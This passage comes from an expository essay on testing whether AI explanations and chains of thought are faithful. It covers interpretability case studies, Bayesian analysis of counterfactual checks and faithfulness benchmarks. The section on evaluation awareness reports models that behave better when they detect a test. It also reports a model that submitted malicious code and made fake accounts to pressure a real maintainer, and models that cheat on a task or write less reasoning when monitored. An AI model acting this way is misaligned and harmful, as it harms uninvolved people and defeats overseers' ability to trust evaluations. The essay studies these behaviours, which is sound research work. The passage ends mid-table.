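In the last row, the pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of zero, so the scores don't identify the right one. The networks reduced this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

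A tester can tell the algorithms apart by examining a network's scores, but not by seeing only its correct answers. Zhong and colleagues compared networks with ordinary attention, which can vary how much weight it gives each input, to networks with fixed attention. In a fixed-attention network reduced to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They concluded that small changes in a network's design could make it learn a different algorithm.

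McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each group of units in the networks approximately narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network combines the groups to find the answer they all support. McCracken and colleagues compare the two versions to different implementations of a standard method for searching a network of links, which is the same method whether a programmer stores the places still to visit in a linked list or a queue.

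Much the same team later made the stronger claim that the clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally in practice. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the clock network really used the clock algorithm, its activations just after the attention step should have formed a circle across all the pairs of numbers. In both networks they filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity.

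These are two different ways to resolve a conflict between explanations. The first is to describe both more abstractly and count them as one, and the second is to show that one of them was wrong. Only the second removes an explanation from the surviving set. The abstract description used in the first leaves out the detail that predicts which sums are hardest for a pizza network.

An explanation of a network's internals can include a step that was checked only by its inputs and outputs, and several mechanisms might fit that step. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues never explained how the pizza network doubles an angle, which is one step of its computation. They listed that part's outputs for every possible input and confirmed that each was right.

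Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general test for whether two explanations are equivalent, meaning that every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they approximate this by making variants of each model, altering components that play no part in the behaviour. They then test whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is near 1 if similarity doesn't distinguish the two families, and 0 if it always does.

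The method was tested on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. With 100 networks for each algorithm, scores were high for networks with the same algorithm. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method also picked up partial similarity.

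On the task about Juana and Kristi, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This matches earlier work that found different circuits in each family. The answer still depends on the level of detail chosen, and Sun and Toneva report that definitions of equivalence that try to avoid this choice fail.

The method could let an auditor study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works the same way. But it compares the two models without identifying what either is doing, so if the explanation of the small model is wrong, the auditor will carry the mistake over to the large one.

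## How often a wrong explanation passes

Passing a counterfactual check is strong evidence for an explanation if wrong explanations nearly always fail, but hardly evidence at all if they pass almost as often as faithful ones. So two people who expect wrong explanations to pass at different rates can agree on every result of a check and still disagree about what it shows.

### What one pass is worth

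Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if faithful) / P(pass if unfaithful)

Suppose, for illustration, that faithful explanations pass a check 95% of the time and unfaithful ones 70%. A faithful explanation is then about 1.36 times as likely to pass, so a single pass raises a 50% prior probability that the explanation is faithful to about 58%.

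| Evidence | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 58% | 13% |
| Ten passes, fully correlated | 58% | 13% |
| Ten passes, independent | 95% | 70% |
| One pass on a check that only 5% of unfaithful explanations pass | 95% | 68% |

If an explanation that passes one check is certain to pass the rest, the checks are fully correlated, and passing the other nine adds no evidence. Ten rewordings of the same hint may come close to this. The check in the last row is a severe test in Friedman and Duede's sense, and one pass on it provides about as much evidence as ten independent passes on the weaker check.

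A failed check is stronger evidence than a passed one here. Faithful explanations fail 5% of the time and unfaithful ones 30%, so one failure lowers the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 14%. It then takes about six passes to bring the probability back to 50%.

An average pass rate can also hide a limit on how much repeated passes can show. Suppose half of the unfaithful explanations pass 95% of the time, just as faithful ones do, and the other half pass 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but ten passes now raise an even prior that an explanation is faithful to only 67%. A thousand passes would leave it at 67%, because the check can't distinguish the first half from faithful explanations. Critics of counterfactual checks think this first group is large. A defender has to argue that it is small, or that the explanations in it differ from the faithful one only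 in ways that don't matter.

### Three hundred passes in a row

If an explanation passes n checks with no failures, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. An explanation that failed 1% of the time would pass 300 checks in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 straight passes suggest a failure rate of at most 1%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports 95% intervals that reach about 0.7% for observed rates near zero in 500 trials, compared with 0.6% from the rule of three.

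The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Three hundred passes on medical records don't limit how often the explanation could fail on moral dilemmas, or in real use if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Random testing also tends to miss rare failures. If the explanation fails only on a kind of prompt that turns up once in 10,000, a tester who draws 300 prompts at random has a 97% chance of not drawing one.

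The rule also bounds the rate of wrong predictions, not the probability that the explanation is unfaithful. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's unfaithful account of how it adds would pass any number of checks on sums the model gets right.

### When the answer doesn't change

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the most widely copied checks. The test inserts a word or two into a question. If the model's answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. For example, a model might answer that "a man walks his dog" implies that an animal is present, then answer differently when the text says "robotic dog". An explanation of the second answer that never mentions "robotic" would fail.

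Atanasova and colleagues trained a helper model to find word insertions that change the answer, and also tried random insertions. In the worst combination of model and dataset, the helper's insertions exposed an unfaithful explanation for 46% of the questions. When failures found by either method were counted, the highest figure was 59%. The pass rate therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the tester searches. A later paper, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), uses 20 insertions per question, each an adjective placed before a noun or an adverb before a verb.

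If the answer stays the same, the test provides no evidence about the explanation. The inserted word may not have mattered, in which case the explanation is right to leave it out. Or the word may have cut the model's probability of answering "yes" from 90% to 55%, a large effect that still doesn't change the answer. As with the edited photographs, counting these cases as passes inflates the score. An explanation that repeated the whole question would also never fail, because it would mention every inserted word.

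Siegel and colleagues proposed a correlational version in 2024 to deal with both problems. It measures how far the answer probabilities move, as half the sum of the absolute changes:

shift = ½ Σ |p(answer before) − p(answer after)|

In the example, the probability of "yes" falls by 0.35 and that of "no" rises by 0.35, so the shift is 0.35. The score is the correlation, over many edits, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the edit. An explanation that just repeats the question gets no credit, because it mentions every edit, whatever the size of the shift.

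The two versions can give very different results for the same models. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* applied both to eight models that answer questions about photographs. Scores on the original version ran from 0.86 to 0.96 out of 1, while the correlations ran from 0.09 to 0.32. In all 16 comparisons, explanations that the models wrote after answering had higher correlations than reasoning they wrote beforehand. This is some evidence against the view that reasoning written before the answer better shows what produced it.

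Some faithful explanations may also fail the check, because a model's answer can change even when the missing object didn't matter. The researchers used an image editor to remove objects, and they checked one model by having the editor reproduce 500 photographs with nothing removed. When the model reasoned before answering, its answer changed in 8.0% of cases, compared with 13.8% when the editor removed an object.

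### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies to both versions. They argue that such tests only compare a model's outputs with one another, and so measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. When they ran several of these tests on the same explanations, the results often conflicted, which would be odd if all the tests measured faithfulness.

Their own measure estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, without editing the input. It then compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1. They describe this as a measure of self-consistency as well.

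Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that self-consistency is worth training for. They regard faithful self-description as a special case, in which a model's description of its behaviour has to match that behaviour over many inputs. This is close to what defenders of counterfactual checks want from an explanation. But Pres and colleagues point out that training can produce the match either by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to fit it. They also want to keep the ordinary training objective alongside consistency to rule out trivial solutions, since a model that gave the same answer to everything, and said so, would be perfectly consistent.

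### Testing the tests

Estimating the two pass rates requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava obtain these by editing models in ways that reveal which of two explanations is right. For example, if a model answers that Rihanna isn't a researcher because it has stored her occupation as singer, an explanation that cites her album sales is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then count how often a test gives the faithful explanation the higher score, which random guessing would do half the time. The method gives unusually clear answers, but only about reasons simple enough for researchers to edit into a model.

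In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) relied on human judgment instead. Two experts labelled over 1,000 chains of thought that four models had written about logic, general knowledge, algebra and biology. The researchers then compared these labels with the results of five tests. Four of the tests edit the reasoning, and the fifth shuffles the answer options. A chain of thought passes if the answer changes.

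They published summary scores, not pass rates. But for Llama 3.1's algebra problems, the scores imply that the experts labelled 54 chains of thought faithful and 22 unfaithful, and that the tests treated them as follows:

| Edit to the reasoning | Faithful, passed | Unfaithful, passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a mistake | 48 of 54 (89%) | 8 of 22 (36%) | 2.4 |
| Cutting it short | 43 of 54 (80%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 1.8 |
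| Deleting steps | 46 of 54 (85%) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 1.4 |
| Rewording it | 43 of 54 (80%) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 1.3 |

The invented ratio of 1.36 is realistic for the last two of the four. A pass on the best one would raise a prior of 50% to 71%.

Algebra is a favourable case because each step depends on the one before, so a planted mistake is likely to matter. Across all sixteen combinations of model and subject, the tests agreed poorly with the experts. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.20 for adding mistakes, 0.14 for rewording and under 0.10 for the other three tests. It ranged from −0.20 to 0.54, where a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The extremes may partly be noise, since the biology set has only 78 questions.

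The experts' labels may also be unreliable, because the experts couldn't see inside the models and relied on signs in the text, such as a skipped step or a conclusion that reversed without a reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 has no such flaws, and the experts would probably have called it faithful. On the algebra problems, a language model judge that only read the reasoning agreed with the experts far better than most of the tests did, with a kappa of 0.45 to 0.67. We would expect this if the judge and the experts were looking for the same signs, whether or not those signs track what happened in the network. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the signs with evidence from inside the models.

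### Asking for more than an effect

A tester can lower the pass rate of wrong explanations by adding a second requirement. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) gave twelve open reasoning models flawed reasoning, presented as the models' own, and let them continue from it. The flawed reasoning always supported a different conclusion from the one the model had reached on its own.

Their first condition, causal influence, is that the planted reasoning must change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer. The second, stance consistency, is that the reasoning, any explanation and the answer must all support the same conclusion, unless the model openly says what was wrong with the earlier step. A model can therefore reject the planted flaw and still be consistent if it says why, but not if it reasons to the flawed conclusion and then gives a different answer without comment,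 which Han and colleagues call a silent correction.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Most failures came from inconsistency after the flawed reasoning was inserted, and fewer came from a lack of causal influence. A check that tested only whether the edit had an effect would therefore have passed many outputs that the stricter check rejected.

Qwen3-32B met both conditions 73% of the time, while gpt-oss-120b met them 28% of the time. Models did worst on code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and best on legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues think this is because a model has to correct a mathematical error somewhere before it can reach an answer, while a legal argument can go several defensible ways. Two families of models scored 10 to 14 points lower after their developers followed training on worked examples with reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded correct answers.

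A model that silently corrects a planted mistake at least gets the right answer, but the correction shows that its written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it got there. However, both conditions test only text, and Han and colleagues call their measure a behavioural proxy. An invented explanation would satisfy both conditions if it were coherent and responded to edits in the right way.

### Who decides what counts as a pass

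Hint tests require a person or program to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 cases from the *Lie to Me* experiments in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns, then had a panel of three language models examine whatever the patterns missed. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

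| | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hints about the user's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hints from a grading script | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

The choice of classifier reverses the order of Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Of the twelve models, the panel ranks Qwen3.5-27B first and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth, while Claude ranks them seventh and third. *Lie to Me* gave a range of 39.7% to 89.9% for the twelve models, which matches Claude's verdicts. The panel's verdicts range from 37.1% to 98.9%.

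The disagreement is greatest over hints about the user's opinion. In 883 of those 2,034 cases, the panel counted the reasoning as faithful and Claude didn't, and the reverse happened only twice. Young attributes this to the classifiers applying different standards. A model might write that the user prefers option B, work through the problem as if that were irrelevant, and choose B. The model has then mentioned the hint without writing that its answer depended on it.

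Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is right. The stricter standard is closer to what a faithful explanation requires, since the hint changed the answer in all of these cases. But a strict classifier can also fail honest reasoning that acknowledges the hint in an unexpected way. The value of a pass depends on the ratio between the rates at which faithful and unfaithful explanations pass, and nobody can calculate that ratio for the three classifiers without knowing which explanations were faithful.

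### Models trained to pass

Developers can also train a model to pass the check, which might make its explanations more faithful or might only teach it what the check rewards. Hase and Potts (2026, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*) rewarded models for reasoning that let a second model, the simulator, predict their answers to altered questions. Some questions contained a hint, and the simulator had to predict the model's answer with the hint removed. When the simulator got this wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to say that the hint had influenced it, and they trained the model on rewrites that led to correct predictions.

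In one example, the question is whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion and gave the same answer, but the only reason it offered was that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then said it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and agreed with the user. The training rewards the model only for saying that it is giving in, so it does not discourage giving in.

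A model could pass this check by confessing to every hint, so Hase and Potts use a score that punishes false confessions:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A model that always reported being influenced by a hint would score zero. Training gpt-oss-120b raised its score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the share of influenced answers that the model reported as influenced rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to types of hint that the model hadn't seen in training. This is good evidence that the model learned to report real influences on its answers.

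The trained model seems to have learned something fairly narrow, though. Training on general questions, such as the same question about a different substance, improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. Training on one type of question, hints or general, did not help with the other. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B, its score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. They suspect that language models handle negation badly. An auditor can infer little about how a trained model handles the second kind of hint from its pass on the first.

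Other tests show a similar pattern. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one of four tests that edit the reasoning, then measured them on the other three. Scores rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. If training on one test did not affect scores on the others, we would expect about 36 increases on each dataset.

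Improving a model's result on one test sometimes worsened its result on another. In 8 of 12 cases, training models to respond to added mistakes made them worse at keeping the same answer after a harmless rewording. This makes sense, because one test rewards a model for changing its answer after an edit and the other for keeping it. When the researchers merged two trained versions of Llama 3.1, scores on three of the tests more than doubled, but the rewording score got worse.

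Sun and colleagues also used a test that alters the network itself, making a model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Training on the editing tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, which is hard to explain if the models had learned only to produce text that passes those tests. But the average gains were at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ranged from roughly a fifth to about 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning test directly, depending on the editing test and the dataset.

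## Whether models behave the same when they are tested

Even a long run of passes is weak evidence about real use if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Researchers call detecting these signs evaluation awareness. People who treat a pass as strong evidence about real use have to assume that evaluation awareness is rare or has little effect on the model's behavior.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which an agent must cross a grid containing deadly lava. The agent is tested on 1,000 layouts, all with blue guardrails around the safe bridge. In real use, only half the layouts have guardrails. Three possible agents cross safely in every test. The first avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. The second follows the guardrails and fails without them. The third minimizes its steps, so it uses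 the bridge when it detects plenty of guardrails and otherwise risks a shortcut through the lava.

The agent that steers by the guardrails has the kind of flaw that an underspecified pipeline can produce. The agent that takes shortcuts uses the guardrails to tell which setting it is in. The tests can't distinguish either agent from the safe one.

### The theorem

Santos-Grueiro turns this into a general result. A history, h, is a sequence of inputs to a model and its responses. An evaluation regime, E, is a finite test procedure such as a benchmark, and H_E is the set of histories that a tester can observe under it. A hypothesis, θ, specifies how the model would behave after every possible history, including those outside H_E. It does this through a policy

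π_θ(a | h, z)

which gives the probability of each response a after history h, when the model also has access to cues z that may indicate a test.

The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis under which each test result is as probable as it is under the true hypothesis. Only these hypotheses would survive if the tester could repeat the same tests forever.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

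- The tester observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
- Some of the hypotheses under consideration let behaviour depend on the cues z.
- At least two hypotheses agree on every tested history and differ on some untested one.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that no test within the regime can distinguish those two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of a whole test session is the product, over all turns, of the probability that the tester sends that input and the probability that the model gives that response. The tester's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses because the procedure is the same. The model's are also the same, because the hypotheses agree on how it responds after every tested history, whatever cues the test supplies. The products are therefore equal, and they stay equal after averaging over the cues. Any set of results is equally likely under both hypotheses,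 so no way of scoring the results can favour one.

The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything a tester can see, it follows almost immediately that the tester can't separate them. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility, and accepts that behavioural tests can still find failures. Models that behave differently when tested can exist, since Santos-Grueiro built a small language model that complied when the prompt clearly signalled a test and behaved differently when the signal was less explicit.

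### What awareness adds to finite testing

Much of this is the ordinary problem of drawing conclusions from a finite number of tests. In the four-cue example, 32 possible rules still fit the results after eleven prompts, and none of them depended on the model recognising a test.

Testers can usually judge a model from a sample of cases because random samples tend to be representative. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases. If a tester draws 300 real cases at random and the model treats them like any others, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 0.9^300, which is less than one in a trillion. But if the model always detects the test and behaves well when it does, the tester will see no misbehaviour however many cases they draw.

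How far behaviour can differ depends on how much the model can tell about its setting. Let R be the setting, which is equally likely to be a test or real use, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of behaviour, Santos-Grueiro shows that

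V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

where the information is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.

Suppose the only clue to the setting is a yes/no signal that is right 60% of the time. Then I(Z; R) is about 0.02, and no kind of behaviour can be more than 20 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. The limit is 2 points if the signal is right 51% of the time, and 86 points if it is right 90% of the time, which rules out very little.

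A developer who makes tests hard to distinguish from real use therefore gets a guarantee that holds whatever the model is trying to do. But Z covers the model's whole input, so an implausible file name or a suspiciously neat dilemma can also help the model tell that it is being tested.

### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the main findings in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered whether it was in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once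 it told them that a monitor was watching. The text that many counterfactual checks rely on can therefore change when a model is told it is being monitored.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety tests, used evidence from inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that scored 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, all slightly older Anthropic models, and higher still for Mythos 5.2.

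Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran models through 100 simulated hacking exercises that were really tests of alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developers intend. The table combines their results with the others.

| What the researchers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning considered whether it was in an evaluation | Mythos 5.2 | 96% |
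| Its activations connected awareness of a test to a choice | Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test | Mythos 5 | 2% |
| It identified an alignment test when asked afterwards | Mythos 5 | 45% |
| Its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated | GPT-6 Astra | 89% |

The two figures for Mythos 5 come from the same exercises. When asked, the model could often work out the purpose of the exercise, though the question may have suggested the idea. A tester who only searched its reasoning would have concluded that it almost never suspected anything.

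A high rate of suspicion isn't necessarily a problem. If a model suspected a test in 96% of both tests and real conversations, its suspicion wouldn't indicate which setting it was in. Suspicion seems to be far less common in real use, at least at OpenAI. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI as finding signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the result only if it also changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 30% of tests, the tester measures a misbehaviour rate of 7%, which isn't far from 10%. If it recognises 96%, the tester measures 0.4%. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

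A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming task that offered a tempting way to cheat. When peralice added one line to the start of the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%.

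This is a counterfactual check on test awareness, and Fable 5.2's behaviour changed as the awareness explanation predicts. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the main result comes from a single task. The line could also have worked as a hint to behave well, whatever the model believed about its situation.

### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, in an exercise that gave it access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project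 and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model called the people involved "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 may have attacked because nobody had told it that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. If so, that information should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the episode. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, changed "personas" to "people", and added up to 16 clarifications. Some were evidence, such as the fact that a target's account had existed long before the exercise. Others were explicit statements, for example that the targets were out of scope and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then continued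 the task from the edited summary, while another model simulated the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared one in all 25 replays with every clarification in place. By the rule of three, clarifications like these would stop the model at most about 12% of the time in this scenario. This is strong evidence against the idea that it attacked because it lacked these clarifications.

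At least two other explanations are possible. Mythos 5 may not have believed the clarifications, or it may have believed them and attacked anyway because its decision didn't depend on whether the maintainer was real. A developer would want to know which, since the first problem calls for improving how the model weighs evidence and the second for changing what it is willing to do.

The researchers also asked the model direct questions in the same situation. With about four clarifications, it became more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. That suggests indifference but doesn't prove it, because a model could draw on the summary to answer a direct question and still rely on a different assumption while it works.

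Other results suggest that Mythos 5 did not believe the maintainer was real. When the researchers told it to investigate the question, it concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated. Its reasons were poor. When asked about this directly, it cited a file in the maintainer's project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, but many human programmers keep such a file.

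As the attack went on, Mythos 5 stated more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications. The evidence didn't justify this shift. When the researchers had another model review what Mythos 5 had seen during the 25 replays, the reviewing model found net evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, and net evidence for a connection in only 1.

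Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the model's conclusions depended partly on which ones would let it finish its task. If they are right, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was simulated because it was already attacking, even though it gave that conclusion as its reason for the attack.

When the researchers added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 replays, so it wasn't simply ignoring the summary. Sixteen clarifications had not changed its behaviour, perhaps because the summary still listed the attack among the next steps and none of the clarifications cancelled that plan.

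A tester can therefore change a prompt without changing what the model believes. In the corner-kick example, the explanation cites a line in the prompt, which the tester can delete. An explanation that cites one of the model's beliefs is harder to check, because the tester can only add sentences to the prompt, and the model may not believe them. Similarly, a model may not believe a statement that it isn't being tested, and a suspicious model might even treat the statement as a sign that it is.

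The maintainer's side of the exchange was simulated in the replays, so a model that doubted the exchange was real would have been partly right. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of replays whether its tools were returning simulated results, so disbelief probably doesn't explain its behaviour. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

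Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But the size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap for just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

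The 100 simulated exercises show why it would help to change a model's awareness directly. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
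| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles disappeared. Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models became better behaved or better at recognising tests.

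To separate these explanations, researchers can find a pattern in a model's activations that indicates it has recognized a test, suppress that pattern, and run the evaluation again. This method changes the network's activations directly, so it doesn't depend on the model treating a statement in its prompt as true.

Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of the main behavioural tests, the model's activations indicated that it recognised a test although its written reasoning didn't mention one. When the researchers suppressed this signal, some of the model's alignment scores got worse. This suggests that recognising the tests had made the model behave somewhat better.

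A worse score could also mean that the suppression damaged something else the model needs to behave well. Suppressing an unrelated pattern by the same amount would help to rule this out, much as Yavuz compared the selected neurons with random ones. An unchanged score could mean either that recognition of the test had no effect on behaviour or that the model also represented the test in a form that the suppression missed.

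Evaluators can suppress a model's awareness of being tested only if they have access to intervene on its internals, and most outside evaluators don't. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need deeper access to counter this awareness when it never appears in the model's written reasoning. Apollo warns that without such access, governments and other outside parties may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about the risk of losing control of their models.

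## Which further constraints remove the most explanations

After a pass, a tester has three main ways to eliminate more explanations. They can choose tests on which the remaining explanations disagree, intervene more deeply in the system, or rule out some kinds of explanation in advance. Ruling out kinds of explanation in advance can remove far more explanations than any single test, but it may also remove the right one, and the tester would need a test to discover that.

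### Tests on which the survivors disagree

In the four-cue example, five results left 2,048 possible rules. The table shows what four of these rules predict when the tester removes two cues at once. Each column heading lists the cues that rule requires for the model to answer "plausible".

| Cues removed | A | A, and B or C | A, and B or D | A, and any two of B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | implausible | implausible | implausible | implausible |
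| C and D | plausible | plausible | plausible | implausible |
| B and C | plausible | implausible | plausible | implausible |
| B and D | plausible | plausible | implausible | implausible |

Removing A and B can't eliminate any of the four rules, because all four predict the same answer. Removing C and D could eliminate three rules or only one. Removing B and C always eliminates two, and then removing B and D leaves one.

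If each test has two possible results, no strategy is guaranteed to single out one of C candidates in fewer than log₂ C tests, rounded up. That is 2 tests for four candidates, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million.

Choosing prompts well reduces the number of tests only if something else has already narrowed the list of rules. If the tester treats all 2,048 rules as possible, every untried prompt splits them exactly in half, so no prompt is a better choice than another and the tester has to try all eleven that remain. With ten cues, the tester would have to try all 1,013 remaining prompts.

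The tester also has to think of the rival explanations. One way to find them is to train several models on the same data and force them to differ. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) did this with images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training images the tiles always matched, so a handwritten 0 appeared with a house number 0, a pullover and a car. A model could therefore learn the task from any one tile.

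Teney and colleagues then tested models on images in which only one tile still predicted the label. Models trained in the ordinary way scored 99.8% when that tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, which is chance, when it was any other tile. Changing the random starting weights didn't change this, so an auditor who only retrained the model a few times would have found no sign of the other three rules.

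To find those rules, the researchers trained several models together and penalised them for being sensitive to the same parts of the image. For each pair of models, the penalty was

cos²(θ)

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients, which list how strongly each pixel affects the output. The penalty is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

This penalty didn't work well alone, because models could avoid it by relying on different isolated pixels. Even with 1,024 models, the best scores on the other three tiles were only 58% to 67%. Teney and colleagues added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. With both penalties and some further training, eight models were enough to include a good one for each tile.

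| Tile that predicts the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight models forced to differ | Training on that tile directly |
|---|---|---|---|
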